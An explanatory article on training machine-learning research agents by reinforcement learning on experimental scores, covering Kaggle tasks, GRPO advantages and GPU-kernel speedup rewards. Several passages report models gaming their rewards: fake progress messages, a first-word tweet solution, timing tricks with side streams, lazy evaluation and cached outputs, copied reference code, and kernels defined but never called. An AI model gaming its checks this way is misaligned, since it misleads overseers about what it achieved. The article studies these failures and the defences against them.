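# Reinforcement learning of research agents on experimental-outcome rewards

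## What does it mean to train a research agent on experimental outcomes?

A research agent is a language model that proposes, writes and runs experiments, usually with tools and over repeated attempts. Most work on training such agents has them do machine learning research, because its experiments are programs that a computer can run and score without a laboratory. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for what it did. When developers train a research agent on experimental outcomes, the reward comes from the measured result of the agent's own experiment, such as the accuracy of a classifier on new data or the running time of a GPU program. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the better ones more likely.

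When an agent's score rises during training, the agent may have become better at choosing experiments, or it may only be writing code that crashes less often. Neither skill is sure to carry over to tasks it wasn't trained on. Tracing how the score from one experiment changes the agent's weights shows why these possibilities are hard to separate.

### The training loop

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a loop of this kind. The prompt describes a task from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, and explains where the data are, what the features mean and which metric the grader uses. The model replies with a complete script. A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs the script under a time limit and records its running time. If the script finishes, the grader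 scores its predictions, and the reward is that score minus a penalty for running time. The training algorithm then updates the model's weights, and the updated model writes the next scripts. Later prompts also include one of the better earlier scripts, with its score and running time, and ask the model to improve on it.

Researchers must decide what reward to give a script that crashes. Tian and Yang penalize the time a script takes, and a script that fails on its first line uses almost none. If failure had earned a reward of 0, the agent would have scored best by failing immediately. They therefore treat every failed script as if it had used the full time limit and add a penalty of -10. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) also starts a failed program at -10, but adds 0.1 for each stage the program completes, such as loading the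 data, so that a nearly finished program scores higher than one that fails early. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a failed experiment a reward of 0.

Si and colleagues also split the work between two models, a proposer that writes the idea in plain language and a builder that turns it into code. Training updates only the proposer's weights. In Tian and Yang's Kaggle loop, one model does both jobs, so a single reward depends on both the idea and how well the model coded it.

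### Fixed models inside a scaffold

Tian and Yang note that most agents for machine learning tasks are not trained this way. Developers instead take a finished model and add a scaffold, a program that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a search procedure. The AIDE scaffold, for example, keeps a tree of candidate scripts and at each step has the model repair a broken script or improve the best one.

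A research agent can improve its results over many experiments even if its model's weights never change, so Yang and colleagues' objection that such agents "do not improve with more experience" is right about the model but too strong about the whole system. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, that looked for a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. They made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The Opus agent reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990, without any update to its model's weights. The GPT-5.5 agent's weights were not updated either.

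The code and the record of earlier runs had improved, but the model had not changed. Without that code and record, it would start its next project exactly as it started this one. Training changes the model itself, so the effects of the rewards, useful or harmful, carry over to every later prompt. The two methods are easy to combine, as Tian and Yang do with their archive of earlier scripts, but a good final score from a combined system doesn't show which method produced it.

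### New data and new tasks

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the model on training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and hold out test data for a final estimate of performance. They need the separate test set because a version chosen for its validation score tends to look better on the validation data than it really is.

Training a research agent also involves dividing tasks into those used for training and those used for evaluation. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang et al., 2025) collected more than 200 Kaggle competitions and set aside 150 for training agents and 50 for evaluating them. A held-out task, one that gave the agent no reward during training, is a much harder test than new data from a task it trained on.

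Yang and colleagues trained their model separately on each competition and used the score on the test split as the reward. Training repeatedly updated the model's weights based on these scores, so the test split served as validation data for the agent, even though the individual scripts never trained on its labels.

### Execution, judgment and recipes

In one of these competitions, entrants build a classifier that recognizes diseases in photographs of leaves. An agent could raise its score by getting better at execution, which means turning an idea into code that runs, is correct and finishes within its limits. The first step is reading the image files, and Yang and colleagues found that even this was difficult for a small model.

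Judgment means choosing which experiments to run, predicting their results and drawing the right conclusions from them. Suppose a script with a larger network and twice the training time scores 0.05 higher than the previous one. An agent with good judgment would also train the old network for twice as long before attributing the gain to the larger network.

The agent might also learn a task-specific recipe, which is a solution that it knows scores well on one particular task. For example, it might learn that a certain pretrained network does well on these leaf images at a certain image size. It would then write that solution on its first attempt, and anyone who saw only the score could mistake the recipe for excellent judgment. The recipe would be useless in a competition about sales figures.

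The line between recipes and judgment is not sharp. Starting from a pretrained network is a recipe that works on many image tasks, and knowing when to use it is much of what people mean by an engineer's judgment. Held-out tasks are therefore important, because they show how broadly a recipe applies.

### From a score to a change in the weights

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given situation. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of outputs that did well and lower that of outputs that did badly. For an agent that writes one script per prompt, the formula in Yang and colleagues' paper reduces to

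$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attempts, and the model's weights are $\theta$. The prompt is $s$, the script is $a$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes that script in reply. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the script more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}$ is how much better the script scored than comparable attempts did on average, whatever the reason. A positive advantage moves the weights in the gradient's direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage affects how far they move.

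The average needs an estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that both Yang and colleagues and Tian and Yang use, normally relies on a second model that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

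Every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a script has a sound choice of network but crashes because of a misspelled file name, training penalizes the network choice and the misspelling equally.

Groups also take a lot of compute when each member is an experiment. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, which required only text generation. Si and colleagues used groups of 128 ideas for how to train a small language model, and each idea ran on eight GPUs, so one group occupied 1,024 GPUs.

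Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the leaf task. One crashes and scores 0, and the others score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.90. The mean is 0.58 and the standard deviation is about 0.34.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed script | 0 | -0.58 | -1.69 |
| Working script A | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Working script B | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Working script C | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

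The largest signal by far concerns the crash. About 95% of the variance in these scores comes from the gap between crashing and running, and only 5% from differences among the three scripts that ran. Script A is a mediocre solution, yet the update makes it more likely, because it beat an average that the crash had dragged down. Take the crash away and the mean rises to 0.77, the deviations become -0.07, -0.05 and 0.13, and scripts A and B now lose probability. So while crashes are common, the rewards mostly teach the agent to write code that runs, and early gains may be mostly execution. Differences between ideas come to dominate only once most attempts work. (The advantage is not the whole update, since the gradient term differs from script to script as well, but it is the part that depends on the score.)

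A harsher penalty for crashing strengthens the effect. If the crash scored -10 instead of 0, GRPO's advantages for the working scripts would be 0.56, 0.57 and 0.60, so GRPO would reinforce a script that scored 0.90 only slightly more than one that scored 0.70.

Some results from real agents are consistent with the arithmetic above. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares a reward that gives credit for intermediate steps, such as producing a valid submission file, with one that gives credit only for correct format and top performance. Without the intermediate credit, a 30-billion-parameter model's rate of valid submissions fell from 100% to 86.4%. This is weak evidence because the test set probably had only 22 tasks, which would mean a drop of three tasks, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rate was 77.3% under either reward.

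When all attempts at a prompt score nearly alike, the standard deviation is tiny, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that dividing by it can make the updates unstable. Four scripts that score between 0.900 and 0.903 may differ only in their random seeds, but GRPO would magnify that difference until it looked real. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division, leaving the values in the table's "score minus mean" column.

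### Three test beds

Much of the evidence on trained research agents comes from three sets of tasks, and they leave different amounts of room for judgment.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into an offline test. The agent submits a file of predictions, which local code grades, and earns a bronze, silver or gold medal based on where its score would have placed on the human leaderboard. Researchers with less computing power often use only the 22 easiest competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. The results can show whether an agent picks a suitable approach and spends its time well, but not whether it would have found a problem worth working on. Each competition supplies a clear question, clean data and a metric, and Chan and colleagues point out that real research often lacks all of these. Early scores also depended heavily on execution. GPT-4o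 with the AIDE scaffold produced a valid submission in only 54.9% of its runs, so an agent could have moved up many places on the benchmark just by submitting valid files more often.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a GPU. It contains 250 pieces of code written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. The model writes a replacement for each piece, and the grader compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and then times both. The metric, $\mathrm{fast}_p$, is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the original. At $p = 0$ it measures only correctness, which is a matter of execution. Results at higher thresholds depend more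 on judgment about which operations to speed up and how. That judgment is narrow, because the original code already fixes what the program must compute.

A speedup can still overstate the model's ability. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that several groups have found weaknesses in the correctness tests. It also finds that models rarely beat automatic compilation on operations where arithmetic is the bottleneck, so automatic compilation alone may produce the same gain over ordinary PyTorch.

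The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The evaluation organization METR counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer or the kernels, so they have more options than in the other two tasks. When Si and colleagues used the task for training, they fixed the running time at 25 minutes and set the reward to one divided by the final loss.

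A fast time alone is weak evidence of judgment even here. METR (2026) graded the idea behind each record and attributed roughly 21x of the total 31x speedup to shallow or moderate ideas, such as adopting a newly released library. The four records that named an AI agent as co-contributor also fell in that range, though METR thinks four is too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One of those agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a configuration setting, which humans had missed for months. That discovery is better evidence of judgment than many faster times are. But the leaderboard omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many bad ideas came before a good one.

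*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) makes the speedrunning contest more informative by dividing it into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent starts from one record and tries to reach the next. It either gets a hint describing the improvement and only has to implement it, or gets no hint and has to find an improvement itself. Running the same agent both ways, on the same code and hardware, roughly separates its skill at implementing ideas from its judgment about what to try. The separation is only rough because a model that saw the record's code in training effectively has a hint even when none is given.

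## How is an agent trained on the score of a single machine learning task?

The simplest way to train a research agent on experimental outcomes is to give it one task and reward it with its score on that task. Yang and colleagues did this for 12 of the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. For each competition, they used PPO to train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, on that competition alone until the reward stopped rising. Each run took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs.

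In random-acts-of-pizza, one of the competitions, entrants predict whether an online request for a free pizza succeeded. The prompt contains the location of the data, the metric, the installed software libraries and one record from the test data. It also states that the model has no internet access, so the model can't download pretrained networks. The model replies with a plan of three to five sentences and then a complete program, all within 1,024 tokens.

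Yang and colleagues chose these 12 competitions because the untrained model could already produce a valid submission for each, and they wanted to improve its machine learning engineering, not its basic coding. But they required only one valid submission in a batch of 128 attempts. The other 127 programs could all have crashed, so the agent could still have a lot to learn about writing code that runs.

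### The reward

If a program produces a valid submission, the reward is the grader's score, with the sign flipped for metrics where lower is better. A program that fails earns

$$r = -10 + 0.1\,m$$

where $m$ is the number of progress markers, from 0 to 7, that it reached. The markers are short printed messages. They record that the program has imported its packages, loaded the data, defined a model, reported a training loss, finished training, reported a test loss and predicted the test labels. A program that reaches all seven but saves its predictions in the wrong place scores -9.3, while one that can't load the data scores -9.9.

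These messages are supposed to come from a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B with frozen weights, not from the agent. The copy reads each program and inserts a print command after each step. If the agent wrote the messages, it could learn to print "trained model" without training anything, and the reward would reinforce the habit. The frozen copy can't learn to do this because rewards never change its weights.

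Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still cheat by printing the messages from its own code, because the scoring program searches the printed output without checking where the messages came from. Their other safeguard is to keep the reward for the markers small. All seven together are worth 0.7, and a valid submission is usually worth at least eight points more.

Those sizes also make early training mostly a matter of execution. On the pizza task, a logistic regression scored 0.64 and a slower random forest 0.65, a difference of 0.01. Going from a crash at the very last step to the logistic regression is worth 9.94, about a thousand times as much. (Yang and colleagues also weight each update by the program's running time, so that quick programs don't dominate the training.)

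On the lmsys-chatbot-arena task, a valid submission could earn less than a program that crashed on its first line. Entrants predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, and the metric is log loss, which has no upper limit. The untrained model, running in the AIDE scaffold, had a log loss of 11.48, so its reward would be -11.48 with the sign flipped. Yang and colleagues also tried rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 but saw no significant difference.

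### A solution without machine learning

In tweet-sentiment-extraction, entrants receive a tweet and its sentiment and must pick out the words that express that sentiment. The metric is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. If the correct phrase is "so happy" and the program answers "happy", the similarity is 1/2.

Yang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent settled on a program that never opened the training data. The program loaded the test tweets, defined the Jaccard formula and searched each tweet for the word that scored highest. They present this as an agent exploiting the metric.

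The code they print is cruder than that. The program doesn't have the correct phrase, so it compares each word with the whole tweet. In a tweet of ten different words, every word has a similarity of 1/10 to the whole. Python's `max` returns the first item in a tie, so the program picks the first word of every tweet.

This looks more like an easy way to produce a valid file than clever manipulation of the metric. It fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that loading the training data correctly is hard for an agent built on such a small model, so a reward based only on the final score can push it toward solutions that don't use the data. Picking the first word avoids the -10 that a more ambitious program may get for crashing.

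Partial credit doesn't directly penalize this shortcut, because a valid submission receives its own score regardless of which markers it reached. Partial credit only changes how failed attempts rank against each other, which gives the agent a way to progress toward machine learning that works.

With partial credit and the other additions, the trained agent scored 0.596 on this task, against 0.448 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold. Even that result is hard to interpret, because a program that returned every tweet whole would score well wherever the correct phrase is most of the tweet, and Yang and colleagues don't report what such a program would score overall.

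### Partial credit and second attempts

Yang and colleagues found that adding partial credit to plain PPO improved the best solutions by 22% and made average scores rise faster. On the leaf-disease task, one run without partial credit never produced a valid submission. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from better execution, with fewer runs failing completely.

They also tested whether the agent could learn to improve its own work. In half of the training prompts, they gave the agent an earlier solution and its printed output and asked for a better version. At test time, the agent wrote solutions from scratch and then tried to improve them, and the better result counted. They report that this helped on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 8%.

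Most of that average comes from one task. In leaf-classification, where entrants identify plant species, the error fell 74%, from 0.469 to 0.124. The average gain across the other 11 tasks is only about 2%. The leaf result is also uncertain, because 0.469 is the mean of three runs with a standard error of 0.244. Taking the better of two solutions would help somewhat even if the agent had learned nothing about revision.

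The small model was poor at repairing programs that had crashed, so the improvement prompts used working ones. Simpler training methods did not help much on the pizza task. Yang and colleagues had the model write many solutions, kept the higher-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 or 0.62, depending on how they filtered the solutions, and the original model scored 0.60. With errors of around 0.1, these three scores are indistinguishable. The model trained with PPO scored 0.663.

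### Results on the 12 tasks

The main comparison sets the best of 128 programs from each trained model against larger models from 2024 in the AIDE scaffold, which is not an equal search budget. Four of the tasks show how much the results vary:

| Task | Better score | Untrained Qwen2.5-3B with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | Trained Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf classification | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
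| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.951 |
| Essay scoring | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Patent phrase matching | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |

Training clearly helped the small model. Even on patent phrases, where it lost badly to Claude, its score went from almost nothing to 0.527.

The comparison with larger models is less clear. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model did best on 8 of the 12 tasks, but in their table it has the best mean on only 7. Claude did better on essays, patents and leaf diseases, Llama 3.1 405B did better on one tabular dataset, and GPT-4o did better on another. The pizza prompt ruled out downloads. If the other prompts did too, that may explain some of these losses, since pretrained networks are very useful for text and photographs.

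They also report an average improvement of 22% over Claude. This figure averages percentage changes in different metrics, and some of the largest changes reflect poor runs by Claude. On the December 2021 tabular data, the trained model's score was 47% higher. But Claude's mean of 0.645 has a standard error of 0.315 over three runs, which is what two runs at 0.96 and one near zero would give. If that is what happened, the trained model did slightly worse than Claude's successful runs and had a higher average only because it didn't fail.

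The chatbot task has a similar problem. The trained model's log loss was 1.081 and Claude's was 2.211, an improvement of 51%. People can also call a tie, so a program that gave each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third would have a log loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$. The trained model was barely better than this program, which ignores the chatbots' answers, and Claude was much worse.

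These baselines are also old. On the official MLE-bench leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE won medals in 7.6% of the 75 competitions and GPT-4o in 8.6%. In Chan and colleagues' paper, the best of the original 2024 systems, o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 16.9%. By November 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues had reported medals in 70.7% of competitions within 24 hours and 76.0% within 48 (*Pro² Agent*, 2026). Their system runs Gemini models in a scaffold without updating their weights. Yang and colleagues showed that a small model trained on one task can beat much larger models from 2024 at that task, but a current system would be much harder to beat.

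### Better features, fewer bugs or a recipe?

Some of the solutions that Yang and colleagues recorded do show the agent making better choices. On the chatbot task, it first proposed predicting which of two answers people would prefer from the difference in their lengths. Later in training, it added differences in word count and average word length. These are sensible new features rather than bug fixes, but they are small variations on one idea, and the final score was close to that of a uniform guess. Yang and colleagues chose these solutions as illustrations and don't count how many of the agent's changes were of this kind.

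Tian and Yang's later work with Qwen3.5-4B gives a clearer example of a choice that matters. In a competition to identify who wrote horror stories, one trained agent's script fed word counts to a logistic regression and had a log loss of 0.469. A differently trained agent's script combined two types of features with 1,200 boosted trees and did worse, at 0.727. Both scripts ran, so crashes don't explain the gap.

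The plans that the agent writes before its code are unreliable evidence of its judgment. Yang and colleagues print two high-scoring solutions, and in both of them the code does not follow the plan. For essay scoring, the agent plans to use a transformer from `timm`, a library of image models, but its program never imports `timm`. The program uses word frequencies and gradient boosting instead, and scores 0.73. For the pizza task, the agent plans to use Bayesian optimization, a method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try, but its code runs an ordinary grid search. The reward depends on what the code does, so training does not directly penalize a false plan.

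The pizza task also contains a flaw that the agent missed. Chan and colleagues warn that one field in the data, the username of the person who gave the pizza, reveals whether the request succeeded and makes a perfect score trivial, so they recommend dropping the competition. The field comes first in the sample record in the agent's prompt, yet the trained agent scored only 0.663, and the printed solution doesn't use it. It is reassuring that the agent doesn't appear to have cheated, but missing the flaw casts some doubt on its judgment, because anyone who checked which fields went with success would have noticed. However, the agent had to write its whole program after seeing a single record.

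By the end of training, the agent may have learned mostly a specific solution to each task. On the three tasks where Yang and colleagues varied the number of samples, the best of 256 programs was hardly better than the best of 64. This could happen if the model had settled on one good solution and small variations of it, or if it had reached the limit of what a program of 1,024 tokens can do.

The evidence for better execution is the strongest of the three, because the reward penalizes crashes heavily and partial credit helped considerably. The feature changes suggest some improvement in judgment, but a recipe learned for one competition could produce the same scores. Running the pizza model on another text task would help distinguish between these possibilities. Yang and colleagues leave generalization to new tasks, and training one agent on several tasks, to future work. *MLExpert* (2026)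 trains an agent on multiple tasks, excluding any that overlap with MLE-bench.

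## What do models learn when the reward is a faster GPU kernel?

Researchers who reward models for faster GPU kernels usually train one model on hundreds or thousands of tasks and test it on different ones. A high score is therefore less likely to come from a memorized solution than it was for Yang and colleagues' Kaggle agents.

A GPU runs each kernel on many pieces of data at once. Kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication take up most of a large language model's running time. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that a system's speed and cost often depend more on its kernels than on the hardware's peak performance.

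Suppose a network applies a convolution and then three simple functions. PyTorch normally runs a separate kernel for each step, and each kernel writes its output to the GPU's main memory for the next one to read. A programmer can avoid much of this memory traffic by fusing the steps into one kernel that keeps the intermediate values on the chip. Another standard technique is to arrange the data so that neighboring threads read neighboring memory addresses.

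### Turning a speedup into a reward

The speedup $S$ is the reference program's running time divided by the new kernel's. The reference may be ordinary PyTorch or the output of `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler. The compiler fuses many operations, so its output is much harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch.

Speed can only count once the kernel is correct, because the fastest program is one that does nothing. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use a reward whose main part is

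$$r = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the code fails to compile} \\ -2(1-p) & \text{if it passes only a share } p < 1 \text{ of the tests} \\ \mathrm{clip}(\log_2 S,\,-0.5,\,4) & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

Each doubling in speed adds one point to a correct kernel's reward, from the reference speed up to 16x. A correct kernel at 0.8x the reference speed earns $\log_2 0.8 = -0.32$, one at 2x earns 1, and one at 20x earns 4, clipped from 4.32. Despite the correctness gate, an incorrect kernel can sometimes earn more than a correct one. A kernel that fails one of five tests earns -0.4, while a correct kernel at half the reference speed earns -0.5.

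Other papers reward the same kernels quite differently. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) adds 0.3 for correctness to the raw speedup. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) adds 1 to a speedup capped at 3. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) rewards only milestones: 1 for a correct kernel, 2 if it takes at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats `torch.compile` by that margin.

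| Kernel | Mahmud and colleagues | Kevin | Dr. Kernel | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to compile | -3 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Correct, 0.8x | -0.32 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Correct, 2x | 1 | 2.3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Correct, 20x | 4 | 20.3 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

These differences matter because GRPO compares attempts with one another. If the four kernels in the table formed a group, Kevin's reward would have a mean of 5.9 and the update would make the good 2x kernel less likely, whereas with the logarithmic reward the mean would be 0.42 and the 2x kernel would become more likely. Very large speedups are also the most likely to be measurement errors, so letting one dominate the update is risky.

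### Credit for earlier attempts

Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. Half were single operations (Level 1) and half were short sequences of operations (Level 2). The model writes a kernel, receives the error message or the measured speedup, and tries again. It gets four attempts in training and eight in testing.

A failed attempt may still lead to a good one, so each attempt also receives part of the credit for what follows:

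$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

Suppose the first attempt doesn't compile, the second matches PyTorch's speed and the third is twice as fast. Their own scores are 0, 1.3 and 2.3. The first attempt's reward is then $0.4 \times 1.3 + 0.16 \times 2.3 = 0.89$, the second's is 2.22 and the third's is 2.3.

The test used 100 unseen tasks, 20 left over from KernelBench and 80 new ones built by Baronio and colleagues using the same method. Each model made 16 runs of eight attempts per task, and the best kernel counted. Unsolved tasks count as 0x in the mean speedup, so dividing that mean by the share of tasks solved gives the mean speedup on solved tasks.

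| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup, all tasks | Mean speedup, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 56% | 0.53x | 0.95x |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85x | 1.04x |
| Kevin, trained on four attempts | 82% | 1.10x | 1.34x |

Training on single attempts mostly taught the model to write valid code. Solving more tasks accounts for roughly three quarters of its gain in mean speedup. Kevin solved no more tasks than this model, but its kernels were faster. That extra speed depends on revision. When each model instead made 128 separate first attempts, Kevin reached 0.65x and the model trained on single attempts reached 0.70x. Kevin therefore seems to have learned to use feedback better, rather than to write better kernels on the first attempt.

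In one run, for example, the task was a 3D convolution followed by three functions that need little compute. Kevin's first attempt fused all four steps and reached 1.06x, and its second didn't compile. The third reordered the loops to improve memory access but slowed the kernel to 0.61x. The fourth tried a different loop order and reached 1.19x. The next two made small changes that didn't affect the speed. On the seventh attempt, Kevin fixed the size of the convolution's window at compile time, which let the compiler unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93x.

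Baronio and colleagues call the last step, loop unrolling, surprising, although it is a textbook technique. The sequence looks like persistent trial and error with sensible ideas. The model could hardly have diagnosed which part of the kernel was slow, because its feedback on a working kernel was a single speedup figure.

Partial credit helped Yang and colleagues' Kaggle agents but backfired in Baronio and colleagues' work on kernels. When they rewarded kernels just for compiling or running, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. Even raising the bonus for correctness from 0.3 to 1 made the model settle for correct kernels and search less for faster ones. These results may not generalize, since *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a reward for AMD hardware that gives 0.4 for compiling because correct kernels are rare early in training.

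### False speedups

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned a model on working programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Other models wrote the first of these programs, and the model itself wrote the later ones. In the reinforcement learning stage, each prompt contained two earlier programs for the same task and their speedups. The model had to explain which was faster and why before it wrote its own, and GRPO updated the weights according to the new program's speedup.

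In the first version, the average speedup appeared to be 18x. KernelBench timed only the GPU's main stream (a queue of work), and the model had learned to put calculations on other streams, so the timer stopped before they finished. Of the 250 programs, 82 used this trick.

Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream, but found other tricks. Some programs returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. Others shrank the batch size or returned stored results from an earlier run. Li and colleagues added checks that the output was a real, computed array, had a second model inspect any sudden jump in reward, and re-measured large speedups on another GPU. With these safeguards, the mean speedup was 3.12x and the median 1.42x.

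Even the corrected mean depends heavily on a few programs. The two best known, at 120x and 64x, contribute 0.74 of the 3.12. In the 64x case, the reference program builds a large matrix that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal and then performs a full matrix multiplication. The model's program instead scales each row of the other matrix. The saving is real, but it is possible only because the reference is so inefficient. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models for Moore Threads GPUs, treats anomalous speedups as failures, and a rule like that might reject this valid kernel.

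Simpler cheats work just as well when the model is weak. In early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues found that it often copied the PyTorch reference, which is correct by definition and runs at 1.0x the reference speed. If every other attempt in the group fails, the copy is the only one with a positive reward, and GRPO strongly reinforces it. They switched to a stronger starting model and gave a score of 0 to any answer that contained PyTorch's own operators. They also fixed a KernelBench bug that let a kernel pass after computing only part of the output, because it could reuse the memory holding the reference's answer.

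Agents can produce false speedups without any weight updates. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that coding agents got apparent speedups above 1,000x by returning cached outputs. Some false results have been published. Dai and colleagues cite a user on X who re-timed a kernel from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, a search system built on language models. The published speedup was 150x, but the user found that the kernel was three times slower than the reference. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's tests with fake speedups of 50x to 120x. *KernelBench-Verified* cites an earlier survey's estimate that KernelBench also overstates correctness on Level 1 by 31%.

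CUDA-L1's remaining gains are also not evidence of skill on new tasks because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it trained and tested on the same KernelBench tasks. Li and colleagues timed the finished programs on four other types of GPU, where the median speedup was between 1.18x and 1.34x, compared with 1.42x on the A100 used in training. These results are useful to anyone who wants to run the programs on other GPUs, but they don't test whether the model can speed up programs for new tasks.

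In an ablation by Li and colleagues, GRPO without earlier programs in the prompt reached a mean speedup of 2.41x and a median of 1.33x. DeepSeek-R1 with fixed weights, but with earlier programs in its prompt, reached 1.41x and 1.17x. They conclude that weight updates are necessary for the best results, but the fixed model had not been fine-tuned on CUDA programs either, so reinforcement learning can't explain the whole gap.

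### Lazy optimization

A kernel can be correct and honestly timed yet offer almost no speedup. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton, a higher-level language for GPU kernels. The models first imitated 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels, then trained by reinforcement learning with three attempts per task. The share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2x as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps.

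Liu and colleagues call the cause lazy optimization. In one example, the model replaced a simple summation with its own kernel and left everything else to PyTorch. The new kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so even eliminating that time would have made no noticeable difference.

They first suspected unstable training. Fixing the instability made the learning curve smoother but didn't raise the ceiling. They then changed the reward, adding the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels:

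$$R = C\left(1 + \min(S, 3) + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. They also dropped from training any attempt whose kernels accounted for less than 30% of the running time. Together, the two changes substantially raised the share of kernels that were 1.2x as fast.

The new term can encourage slow code, although Liu and colleagues argue that it can't because it is at most 1 and the speedup term dominates. It rewards replacing the operations that take the most time, even when the replacements are slower. Suppose PyTorch takes 9 milliseconds for a convolution and 1 for a sum. A program that replaces only the sum, at the same speed, gets a reward of $1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1$. One that replaces everything and takes 20 milliseconds gets $1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5$, although it is half as fast. The improvement at the 1.2x threshold suggests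 that this didn't ruin training.

Liu and colleagues' account suggests that lazy optimization comes partly from difficulty writing fast enough kernels, not just from failing to notice where the time goes. During training, their model tried to write convolutions in Triton but couldn't match cuDNN, NVIDIA's highly tuned library. Leaving the convolution to the library is sensible if the model can't beat it. In their example of a better solution, the model's kernels cover 86% of the running time, and the library still handles the convolution.

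They also credited each attempt with the full rewards of the later ones ($\gamma = 1$), and removing that credit made first attempts substantially worse. They report that comparing each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts in its group also helped. With 16 valid attempts, this only multiplies every advantage by 16/15, so the size of the benefit is a little surprising. The change would matter more at later turns, where fewer attempts remain valid.

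Some programs cheated by defining a Triton kernel and never calling it, so the environment recorded which kernels ran and marked a program wrong if none did. This check reduced the share of cheating answers on Level 2 from about 20% to 3%, and training without it stalled after about 50 steps.

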